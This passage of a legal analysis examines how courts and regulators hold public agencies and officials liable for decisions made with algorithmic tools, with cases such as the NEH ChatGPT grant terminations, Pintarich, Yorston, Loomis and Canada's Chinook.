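# Legal liability of public officials and agencies for decisions made with algorithmic support tools

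## What does it mean to hold a public body liable for a computer-assisted decision?

Public bodies use software to score applications, match records, flag suspicious files and recommend outcomes, and an official usually signs the result. When the result is wrong, the agency, the official who signed, a supervisor or the head of the agency may be held legally responsible. Liability in this broad sense covers more than paying money. A court can annul the decision, a prosecutor can charge an official, and a regulator can act against an agency that nobody has sued.

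Computer-assisted decision-making is already widespread in government. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a government inventory of 3,611 uses of AI in US federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". In the United Kingdom, the Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that a legal charity's register listed 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making by 2025.

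Most of the law that governs these tools is older than they are. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), a work plan from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, notes that the state's use of automated decisions has no specific legal framework, and that public law developed to hold human officials to account. New Zealand has no overarching law either, and its government asked for a review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). Lawyers therefore apply existing rules on public power, civil wrongs, official misconduct and personal data, and these rules have requirements that differ.

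### Full automation and decision support

A decision-support tool is software whose score, match, flag, draft or recommendation an official uses in reaching a decision. In full automation, the system itself makes the decision, such as granting a licence or stopping a payment. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written by Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel for departments that want new legislation, classes both as automated decision-making. Its examples include systems that make a decision, recommend one, summarise a file or only match data. But the legal consequences differ. A system that makes the decision itself needs express authority in legislation, and that legislation must name someone, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility. The statute then treats the system's decision as that person's own.

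Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, sorts systems by the human's role in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers. A human "in the loop" must approve, or can change, the tool's output before it takes effect. A human "over the loop" watches the system as a whole but takes no part in individual cases, and with a human "out of the loop" the system runs alone. Sales thinks an agency with an active human in the loop may have little trouble showing that it has the legal power to use the software. For the other arrangements, the agency has to ask whether the law lets it make decisions this way at all.

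The line between software that aids a decision and software that makes it is not always clear. If an official approves every output without reading the file, the software in effect decides, even though a human formally signs off. Lawyers call this rubber-stamping. The cause may not be laziness but automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even against other evidence. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts a system as automated decision-making if it effectively replaces human judgment instead of aiding it. Carney's main example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised 794,000 unfounded welfare debts.

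### A suspended benefit

Suppose a woman lives on a weekly benefit. The agency's software compares her file with other records and gives it a fraud score of 87 out of 100. A caseworker opens the file, sees the score and suspends the benefit. The score is wrong because the software has mixed her records with those of a stranger with the same name. She goes two months without income and falls behind with the rent.

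The case is invented, but the people and organisations involved are typical. The caseworker signed the decision. A supervisor had told staff to treat any score above 80 as suspect and had set the number of files they must clear each day. The head of the agency approved the purchase of the software, and a private supplier built the scoring model. A minister holds the statutory power to suspend benefits but has never seen the file. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing dispute among scholars over whether responsibility should fall on the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it.

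An agency remains responsible when it hires a supplier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), guidance from the office that investigates complaints against Australian federal agencies, applies the same principles to systems an agency buys as to those it builds. The agency may have a claim against the supplier under their contract, but the woman is not a party to it. She cannot count on product liability law either. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is still considering whether the statutory definition of a "product" should expressly include software.

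The woman can still seek judicial review, claim damages from the agency, take action against an individual official, or complain to a regulator. She can often do more than one of these.

### Judicial review

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public decision was lawful. The defendant is the agency or the minister who holds the power, not the caseworker. In England, according to Sales, the court asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision was within the legal limits of the power, and whether it was within the range of reasonable responses. The court does not normally ask whether the woman committed fraud, so showing that the score was wrong is not enough by itself. She has to show an error in how the agency reached its decision, and two old doctrines give her the most obvious arguments.

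One issue is delegation. When a statute gives a decision to a particular person, that person may not hand it to somebody else without authority. In Britain, the *Carltona* doctrine allows officials in a department to decide on the minister's behalf, but Sales warns against assuming that this permission extends to a computer system.

The other concerns discretion, the freedom a statute gives an official to choose between outcomes, often by using the word "may". The official must make that choice on the facts of the individual case. An official who blindly follows a fixed rule or someone else's advice has "fettered" the discretion, and the decision is unlawful. Sales recalls a case in which the Home Secretary merely acted as a rubber stamp on the advice of others. The woman's lawyers would argue that the caseworker treated 87 as the answer, and could add that a decision-maker must take reasonable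 steps to find the relevant information, and that checking her date of birth would have exposed the mix-up.

The claimant must prove that her version of any disputed facts is more likely than not. Courts rarely hear witnesses in these cases and rely instead on written evidence and the agency's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts fully even where they hurt its case. Sales sees a difficulty for challenges to opaque software, because a claimant in England must start promptly, within three months at most unless the court extends the time, and may not know by then how the score was produced. He suggests that courts might require the agency to explain how the system works where there are signs of a system-wide fault. American courts face a related limit. When they do review the substance of an agency's decision, Caputo observes, they often test whether it was plausible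 rather than whether it was correct.

If she wins, the court will usually annul the suspension. The agency can then decide again, and could lawfully suspend her if it has proper grounds. She should receive her unpaid benefit, because the statute entitled her to it all along, but winning usually doesn't entitle her to compensation for the rent arrears. The United States Code's *Right of review* (2017) makes this division explicit for US federal agencies by lifting the government's immunity for claims "seeking relief other than money damages".

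An appeal to a tribunal may serve her better. Many benefit systems offer what Australians call merits review, in which a tribunal reconsiders the whole decision and can replace it. The tribunal can find that the stranger's records are not hers. Carney notes that Australia relies on merits review more than on courts.

### Damages against the public body

To recover for the arrears, she must claim damages from the agency or the state itself. In common-law countries she must prove a recognised civil wrong, not just that the decision was unlawful. For negligence, she must show that the agency owed her a duty of care, that someone fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused her loss. The standard of proof is again the balance of probabilities. The duty of care is often the hardest part to establish, because courts hesitate to impose one on officials carrying out a statutory scheme.

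An agency is usually liable through vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. For US federal agencies, a statute makes the United States liable, with exceptions, for the negligent or wrongful acts of federal employees within the scope of their employment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (2010).

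That wording matters for software because a scoring model is not an employee. The woman has to find a person whose carelessness led to the suspension, whether the caseworker who did not check or the manager who put the tool into service without testing it. A claim based on the manager's carelessness is harder to win. The Congressional Research Service explains that an exception for "discretionary functions" bars claims that would have judges second-guess decisions grounded in social, economic or political policy, and government lawyers could argue that choosing a fraud-detection system is such a decision.

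### Action against an official

The woman can also try to hold an individual official liable. In most common-law countries outside the United States, the main civil claim is misfeasance in public office. The official must have known, or been reckless about, both the unlawfulness of the act and the harm it would cause. A caseworker who honestly believed the score clearly would not meet this test, but one who suspended the benefit despite knowing that the tool often confused people with the same name might.

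In the United States she would sue under Section 1983, the statute that lets people sue over violations of federal rights. It applies to "every person" who uses state authority to deprive someone of such a right, or who causes the deprivation, according to the text reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Civil Rights (Section 1983, 1988)*. Justia's *Government Violations of Civil Rights* explains that the statute covers only state and local officials, so it does not apply to a caseworker in a federal agency.

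She would then face official immunity, a rule that spares officials from paying damages personally even where they broke the law. The American version is qualified immunity, and the Congressional Research Service's *Policing the Police* gives its two-part test: whether the facts amount to a constitutional violation, and whether the right was "clearly established" at the time. The rule aims to leave officials "breathing room" for reasonable mistakes of fact and law (Congressional Research Service, 2023). As Nielson and Walker (2020) point out in *Qualified Immunity and Federalism*, even an innocent person with serious losses gets nothing from the officer unless the right was clearly established. To show that it was, she would generally need an earlier ruling on very similar facts, and few courts have yet ruled on fraud scores.

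Criminal liability is harder still to establish. In England and Wales, misconduct in public office carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the official wilfully neglected their duty, or committed misconduct so serious that it abused the public's trust. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a plan to replace the offence with two statutory ones, and UK Parliament lists a House of Lords version of the bill dated 21 October 2026. Even without a prosecution, the agency can discipline the caseworker under its own employment rules. Neither prosecution nor discipline is designed to compensate the woman.

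### Action by a regulator

A regulator can look beyond one person's case. Gontarz (2023) argues that it should, because correcting the error in one case leaves a systemic problem in place. If the software confuses people who share a name, for example, it has probably affected more than one person.

Regulators also examine the agency, but what they must establish depends on their powers. A privacy regulator asks whether the agency breached a duty concerning personal data. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that Australian agencies must take reasonable steps to keep the personal information they use accurate, and that a breach can lead to regulatory action and penalties. An ombudsman applies a looser test, whether the administration was lawful, fair and reasonable, and typically makes recommendations. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* notice summarises an August 2025 investigation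 similar to the invented case, into automatic decisions that cancelled income support without considering the job seeker's circumstances.

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to come forward. GovTech Review's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved* reports that in October 2025 Australia's information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies to see how they disclosed their automated decisions. A person harmed by a decision may get a corrected record and an apology through a regulator's work, and sometimes compensation, but the main result is a change in how the agency operates.

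### Does the human in the loop protect the agency?

The caseworker might approve the suspension in ten seconds. Or the caseworker might spend an hour on the file, check the payment records and ring the woman, who does not pick up, and then suspend the benefit because the stranger's records look convincing. The benefit stops either way, and the decision is equally wrong.

In judicial review, the time a caseworker spends on a decision matters a lot. Sales would look for meaningful oversight by someone who had the authority and competence to change the decision and who considered all the relevant data. An agency has a decent answer to the claim that it surrendered its discretion if its caseworker was careful, but almost none if the caseworker was hasty.

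In a damages claim, the hasty caseworker can make the agency's position worse. The carelessness gives the woman the human fault she needs, and the agency may have to pay for it because the caseworker is an employee. With the careful caseworker, she has to look for negligence among the people who chose and tested the tool.

A caseworker who spends only ten seconds on a decision is probably not personally liable, because carelessness alone is not misfeasance and qualified immunity covers many mistakes. But the agency can still lose in judicial review because the caseworker spent so little time on the decision.

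The regulator may care least about how carefully the official reviewed the file. An hour of careful review is some evidence of reasonable steps on that file, but the software is still mixing up records and may also give the next person with a common name a score of 87.

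## Can an agency say that the computer made the decision?

Before a court can hold an agency responsible for a fraud score generated by software, it has to treat the score as the agency's own act, a step lawyers call attribution. Attribution is rarely disputed when a caseworker makes the decision. But software holds no office and has no employment contract, so an agency's lawyers can argue that the software made the choice rather than the staff, or that nobody made a decision for the court to review. Judges have been unreceptive to the first argument. The second has been more successful, and it prevailed in Australia.

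### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds books, archives, exhibitions and research. In the first days of April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, ended at once. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a ruling of 7 May 2026 by Judge McMahon of the federal district court in New York, uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how this happened.

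NEH staff began the review without AI. The President had ordered agencies to stop funding "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), so the staff rated the connection of each grant made since January 2021 to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the Executive Office of the President. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered a grant before.

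Fox wanted more grants to cut, including ones that the staff had marked "not applicable". He put each grant's short description into ChatGPT with the standard question, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and he was unsure what definition ChatGPT used. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

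Many of the answers made no sense. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments and for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome. A discussion series about Chinese American war veterans got a yes, while one for veterans in West Texas got a no.

Fox pasted the answers word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", merged them with the staff ratings and sent the list to NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. He could see that some of the explanations were weak, and on 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant where the spreadsheet showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected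 his advice. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, and Fox sent them from an account outside NEH with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived.

In court, the government's lawyers suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any selection by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, holding that when officials adopt AI-generated classifications in their official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and decided that a yes would count against a grant. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not point to one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

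Most agencies buy a tool rather than write their own prompts, and often nobody on the staff knows exactly what it looks for. The ruling gives some help to a person challenging a decision made with such a tool. Fox had asked ChatGPT about DEI and not about race, yet it marked down a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights. McMahon attributed the racial criterion to the government even though it appeared only in the output, and noted that Fox had done nothing to prevent it.

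But Fox's testimony was unusually helpful to the plaintiffs. He said he agreed with ChatGPT about the documentary because it was "focused on a singular race", and he had earlier run his own keyword search for words such as "tribal" and "gay". An agency whose staff never knew of a tool's hidden criterion, and would have rejected it, could try to distinguish the case. I doubt that would work often, because the judge's reasoning depends on the use of the output, not on whether anyone understood it.

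### Would the grantees have won without ChatGPT?

The government lost on three grounds. DOGE had no statutory power to end the grants. Ending them because of the views they seemed to express, or because the previous administration had awarded them, violated the First Amendment. Choosing which grants to end based on race, religion, sex and similar characteristics violated the equal protection guarantee in the Fifth Amendment.

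The ruling on statutory power would stand even if Fox had not used a computer. Congress gave authority over the grants to NEH's chairperson, and McMahon found that two people from another body had exercised it. Most of the free-speech ruling would stand too. The government did not dispute that it had ended grants over their perceived link to DEI, the staff had made the first ratings themselves, and the wish to clear out "Biden Grants" did not come from software. The equal protection ruling depends most on the AI, because in hundreds of cases ChatGPT wrote the explanation that singled out a race or sex. Fox's keyword search and his testimony might have supported that ruling without ChatGPT's explanations, though perhaps for fewer grants.

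So in the passage on ChatGPT, a single district judge rejected a defence in a case that the plaintiffs would largely have won anyway. Other courts may follow that reasoning but are not required to.

The ruling has a further twist for anyone who relies on a human in the loop. McMahon attributed ChatGPT's output to the government, but refused to attribute the terminations to NEH. McDonald had formally approved them, and he testified that he was "the final decider". The judge did not accept this, because he could not overrule DOGE or explain why it had kept some grants and cancelled others. She called his signature a "fig leaf". A person who cannot say no does not turn someone else's decision into the agency's own. (What the head of an agency should do about staff who use AI unannounced is a matter of supervision, which comes later.)

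The plaintiffs sued Fox, Cavanaugh and the heads of NEH and DOGE only in their official capacities. Such a claim is in substance against the office, so none of them risked having to pay personally. By the end, Adam Wolfson, who had since become acting chair, had replaced McDonald as the defendant for NEH.

The plaintiffs did not seek damages either. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which summarizes one of the two lawsuits in the case, lists the plaintiffs' requests as a declaration, an injunction, class certification and lawyers' fees. McMahon declared the terminations void, ordered the government to withdraw the notices, and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay out the grants, since a claim for money owed under a federal grant may belong in a different court.

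Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that the scholarly societies appealed in August 2025 against an earlier order that had dismissed some of their claims. According to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), that appeal is about the closure of NEH offices and programmes, with argument set for 29 May 2026. It did not contest the ruling on ChatGPT, which the plaintiffs had won.

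### Estonia, Italy and France

European courts had been asked this question earlier. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 1*, and contributors from other countries each explain how their law would treat a restaurant owner when a platform blocks her online application for a €5,000 bonus without giving a reason. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, writing about Estonia, draws on many cases about permits to fell forest. The challengers, supported by an NGO, argued that AI had made the decisions, which Estonian law does not allow where an official has discretion.

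In two rulings of December 2022, the Tallinn Administrative Court said clearly that the forestry authority remained responsible for the legality and justification of its decision even if a computer program or AI had proposed it. However, the authority had used ordinary electronic tools, not AI, and these left its staff free to decide. The court therefore did not have to apply the principle to a decision that software had shaped.

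In April 2019, Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on the education ministry's use of an algorithm to assign newly recruited teachers to schools across the country. Some teachers had been sent to provinces far from home, apparently without regard to their preferences or rank, and could get no explanation. The court held that the rule inside the software was still an administrative rule, which people had made and a machine merely applied. The ministry therefore had to be able to explain it, and judges could review it in full.

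The Council of State went further that December, holding that an agency may use an algorithm in a public decision only if the decision can be attributed to the body that holds the legal power and that body can check whether the result is logical and lawful. This is stricter than the American approach. McMahon treated the government as responsible for ChatGPT's answers because it used them. Under the Italian rulings, an agency should not use a system whose results it cannot check, and the teachers did not have to show that anybody had knowingly adopted a bad output.

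All of this assumes that people know software was involved, and the NEH grantees did not. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The use of ChatGPT came to light only after McMahon ordered fuller disclosure, which produced about 3,700 more documents. In France, as Maximilien Lanna explains in the French answer in Zußner and Wang, an agency that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing has to say so in the decision, and since July 2020 a person can have the decision annulled if that statement is missing.

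### A wrong date on a criminal record

An agency can also accept that the computer is its own but deny that a court has anything to review. New Zealand's justice ministry argued this against Allan Yorston, who in November 2023 asked for a copy of his convictions history, a list generated by computer from the courts' case management system. The conviction dates were wrong because the software replaced each one with the sentencing date once he was sentenced. Convictions from 19 March 2007, for instance, were dated 15 August 2007. Yorston believed that someone had deliberately falsified his record, and he asked the High Court to order a correction.

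The ministry admitted the error and, while the case was running, gave him a new report without the column of conviction dates. Radich (2025), in *Yorston v Attorney-General*, found that this settled the matter in practice, and that the court had no jurisdiction anyway. The judge reasoned that no individual had taken part in compiling the report and that filling it in was "essentially mechanical", so the ministry had made no decision and exercised no public power. The judge added that the result might be different if the ministry had delegated to software a decision that the law would otherwise count as an exercise of power.

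The argument that a computer printout is not a reviewable decision has some merit. Judicial review exists to control the use of power, and a printout that lists dates does not grant or refuse anything. New Zealand courts had earlier taken a similar view of clerical steps, such as accepting an application for processing. If every printout were open to review, people could go to court over typing errors that a phone call would fix.

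The Court of Appeal nevertheless disagreed in *Yorston v Attorney-General*. Writing for three judges, Cull (2026) considered who ran the system rather than who had typed the dates. The ministry had adopted the software and was operating it, and police and judges used its reports every day, above all for sentencing. Producing the reports was therefore an exercise of the government's executive power, and the ministry had "ultimate responsibility" for their accuracy. The judges thought the proper question about a mechanical act is how far a court should go in reviewing it, not whether it can review it at all, but they left the answer for another case.

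This could matter a good deal for decision-support tools. A fraud score, like a convictions history, is not a decision about anyone, but officials rely on it when they make one. On Radich's view, the woman with the score of 87 would probably have to wait until the caseworker suspended her benefit, and then challenge the suspension. On Cull's view, she could argue that she can challenge the score itself, perhaps before she has lost anything.

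Yorston lost his appeal because the ministry had already corrected the errors and a ruling would have changed nothing. The Court of Appeal's remarks about review were therefore not necessary to the result, which makes them persuasive but not binding. I still expect High Court judges to follow them, because three appeal judges considered the point, rejected the lower court's reasoning, and relied on a 2018 High Court ruling that had reached the same conclusion.

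In *Yorston v Attorney-General*, decided on 3 July 2026, the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused permission for a further appeal because no live issue remained. The judges agreed that accurate criminal records are important to the justice system, and that errors in two reports from the same system were a concern. They described the disagreement between the lower courts but did not say which was right.

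Yorston also had a route that did not depend on anyone having made a decision about him. Cull explains that under New Zealand's Privacy Act he could ask the ministry to correct his record, complain to the Privacy Commissioner if it refused, and possibly take the matter to the Human Rights Review Tribunal.

### A letter nobody checked

The best case for the agencies is the Australian decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum in tax and interest, and had asked it to cancel the interest. An officer entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter in which the tax office agreed to accept about A$839,000 by a set date. According to the letter, that figure included interest. Pintarich paid it, but the tax office then told him that he still owed the interest, because the officer had never decided to cancel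 it and the letter was a mistake.

Two of the three judges in the Full Court of the Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but nobody had reached the conclusion it appeared to express. The tax office had therefore made no decision on the interest, and Pintarich could not hold it to what the letter said. The High Court of Australia later refused to hear a further appeal.

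The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought that the legal meaning of a decision had to keep up with how agencies work. Computers now produce outcomes that people used to reach by reasoning, and a test that requires a human mental process will miss more and more of them. He also saw a danger in letting an agency issue what looks like a decision and later disown it by pointing to what an official was or was not thinking, which the recipient cannot know. If the agency has made a mistake, Kerr thought, it should have to defend the decision or admit a legal error in it.

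I find the dissent more convincing on this point, but the majority had a reasonable worry. A tax office sends very many letters. If each one binds the office regardless of what any official intended, a fault in a template could cancel debts that nobody with the power to cancel them has looked at, and other taxpayers would bear the cost.

It is less clear who loses when the letter brings bad news. If a computer sends the woman a letter saying her benefit has ended, and no official has considered her case, the agency may not have made a decision under the majority's test. She would then have no decision to challenge, but she could argue that her benefit never lawfully stopped and that the agency owes her every payment since. An agency that automates thousands of decisions this way may find that none of them is valid. On Kerr's approach, the letter counts as a decision. She can challenge it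 directly, but it has effect until she does, and the time limit for a challenge starts to run. Someone who ignores the letter could be worse off than under the majority's test.

Other legal systems face the same problem with messages on a screen. Under the Austrian answer in Zußner and Wang, the blocked application counts as a formal rejection that the restaurant owner can appeal. The German contributors are less sure, because an appeal in Germany requires a binding determination of someone's rights, and one could read the words "You are not eligible for the bonus" as mere information.

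### Statutes that supply the decision-maker

A legislature can remove much of this uncertainty with a deeming clause, which treats a system's decision as an official's own. Australia's Migration Act has one for certain decisions that the minister arranges for computer programs to make, and Australian social security law has a similar clause. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make decisions that would otherwise fall to the minister's staff. Germany's administrative procedure statute allows fully automated decisions where a law permits them and the agency has no discretion.

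Under a clause like the one in the Migration Act, a decision made by computer is legally the minister's, even if nobody went through a mental process to reach it. The agency therefore cannot say that the computer decided or that there was no decision, and the affected person knows whom to challenge.

A deeming clause establishes whose decision it is, but doesn't make the decision lawful. If a computer refuses a visa and the clause treats the refusal as the minister's, the minister still hasn't read the file. That creates a difficulty for a claimant who needs to prove what an official knew, as in a claim for misfeasance. It may also create one for the agency if the statute required someone to weigh the individual circumstances, a problem that arises even where an official did review the output.

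These clauses usually apply only to decisions that a program makes under an arrangement for that purpose, which excludes fraud scores and draft letters. Pintarich would probably have lost even if the tax legislation had contained such a clause, because the tax office had arranged for a computer to write the letter, not to decide whether to cancel his interest.

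## Does an official's sign-off satisfy a court reviewing the decision?

When an official has signed a decision, the person it affects can accept that the agency made it and still argue that it did so unlawfully. Agencies usually reply that a trained person saw the tool's output, weighed it and decided. Courts in the United States, Canada and England have heard that reply in cases about prison sentences, visas, care budgets, teachers' jobs and police cameras. It is a strong answer to the complaint that software made the decision, but a weak one to the complaint that the agency never tested the tool or that the person affected had no way to check the result.

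### A risk score at sentencing

The best-known ruling in favour of a tool concerns a judge, but its reasoning carries over easily to agencies and their officials. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) recounts that the judge then received a background report with scores from COMPAS. This tool compares an offender with a group of similar people and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high risk on all three scales.

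The report carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. Judge Scott Horne nevertheless told Loomis that the assessment marked him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and the risk tools. He imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

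Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the sentence violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check the secret formula, the score described a group rather than him, and the formula took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused and said he would have passed the same sentence without the score.

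The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without a dissent. The justices accepted that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how it weighed the factors, but Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the report and argue that the score was wrong. They agreed that a sentence that depended on group data would raise a constitutional problem, but saw none in this case because Horne had given other reasons and, in their view, had given the score little or no weight. They cited guidance from the state's corrections department, which expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and said that judges should use the same freedom. They allowed COMPAS to use sex as a factor because it made the predictions more accurate.

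The court also set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing a COMPAS score must carry five warnings:

- The company treats the formula as a trade secret.
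- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Wisconsin has not yet validated the tool on its own population.
- The tool was developed for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress that a judge may "consider" (weigh) the score but may not "rely" (depend) on it. Justice Abrahamson also agreed with the result but complained that the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked.

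The court upheld this sentence because it accepted that Horne had used his own judgment, but that is hard to verify. Horne had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation, which comes close to the use that the court forbade. It was only after Loomis challenged him that he said the tools had made no difference. Loomis's lawyer made the court's task easier by conceding that the sentence would have been unobjectionable without any mention of COMPAS. But an official who has followed a score can usually find other reasons for the same result afterwards, and a court that accepts those reasons leaves the agency with little incentive to check whether the score was right.

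### Visas in Canada

Canada's Federal Court has often heard similar arguments about Chinook, which visa officers use to process applications. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes it as an Excel-based tool that shows an applicant's information in one view and does not use AI. One part sorts the information into columns such as age and marital status, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt.

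Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in Canada. A visa officer in Ankara refused the application, noting that Haghshenas predicted first-year profits of more than $540,000 without evidence of a single client, had budgeted for an office but no warehouse, and had not shown that he could register as a contractor. Haghshenas argued in the Federal Court of Canada that AI had produced the refusal (*Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*, 2023). Justice Brown dismissed the case. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that the officer had made the decision. He held that a court should ask whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

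Brown accepted that AI was involved, which does not fit easily with the department's account of Chinook. Prehar explains in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that nobody had briefed the court on how the tool worked, and that the government had not rebutted what Haghshenas said about it.

Later judges have mostly followed Brown. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a 2024 case in which a woman argued that the officer must have let the software decide, because the refusals for her and her relatives were nearly identical. The court replied that the family had filed the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj*, a 2025 visitor visa case, there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook, and the court added that an applicant needs "clear evidence" that the tool made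 a decision unfair or unreasonable. That rule is demanding because, as Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability*, applicants must show how the technology affected their case, but the information they need is often unavailable.

The court's approach has not changed in its 2026 rulings. Yazdani (2026) reports in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* that the court rejected claims of "mass refusal" in the same permit category that Haghshenas had used. That dispute was about the permit rules and the officer's reasons. Karas, writing in July, still calls *Haghshenas* the leading authority.

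Applicants do much better when they challenge the officer's reasons. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe two study permit refusals from 2023 that Justice Grammond set aside. In one, the officer's notes consisted largely of stock phrases and made no sense on the facts. In the other, the officer had not engaged with the applicant's explanation of her plans. Grammond did not know whether Chinook had caused this omission, but he warned that a refusal may well be unreasonable if the tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

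The Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024) shows both tendencies. Fatemah Mehrara had trained as a chemical engineer and run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic stopped its work. She explained in detail that she wanted a management degree so she could start again. The officer saw no "logical progression" in her plans and doubted she would go home afterwards. Her lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, and that the court should stop presuming that officers who use it have read all the evidence. Justice Battista called the first argument speculative and rejected the second, but he set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why her evidence was unconvincing.

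Government lawyers cannot repair such reasons later. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports a 2026 ruling that sent a student's application back for a new decision because the minister's counsel could not supply the reasoning missing from the visa officer's decision. The ruling is stricter than *Loomis*, where the judge's own later explanation helped to get the sentence upheld.

As usual in judicial review, an applicant who wins gets only a fresh decision. A test that looks mainly at the written reasons also has a weakness. Stock phrases are easy to spot, but a newer tool that drafts text from the applicant's own documents could produce a paragraph that mentions the workshop, the degree and the pandemic, and an officer could sign it unread. A court that reads only the reasons might well uphold the decision. Sometimes the draft will contain an obvious mistake. Sookman (2026),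 a Canadian lawyer, mentions an arbitrator whose decision a Quebec court overturned because a language model had fabricated the reasons. An arbitrator is not an agency, however, and a court can catch this kind of error only if the tool has made something up.

### Care budgets in Idaho and teachers' scores in Houston

In these two American cases, people were involved throughout, but their involvement did not help the public body. Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An assessor interviewed each person and filled in an inventory of their needs, and the state's health department used a formula to turn the answers into a yearly budget. In 2011 many budgets fell, and the letters to recipients did not properly explain why. When the recipients asked for the formula, the department first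 called it a trade secret.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge Winmill of the federal district court held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The department had built it from its own past records, but had thrown out about two-thirds of them because they contained errors or made no sense. He held that the letters also failed due process, because they did not explain the number and people therefore could not contest it. They could appeal to a human hearing officer, but an appeal is of little use to somebody who does not know what went wrong. Winmill ordered the department to correct the defects, and in a settlement the following year the state agreed to develop a new method.

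The assessor in Idaho had contact with the person, often more than a caseworker has, but only before the calculation. Nobody with the power to change the budget routinely asked whether the result made sense for that person, so the process had a "human in the loop" only in a loose sense.

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model from the company SAS that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. Principals also observed lessons, and people made the final decisions about contracts. But the district had set out to remove teachers with low scores, and it could not check the scores itself because SAS kept the source code secret. The district admitted that mistakes could occur, but it would not promptly correct even a known one, because changing one teacher's score could alter others and would require reanalyzing the whole district.

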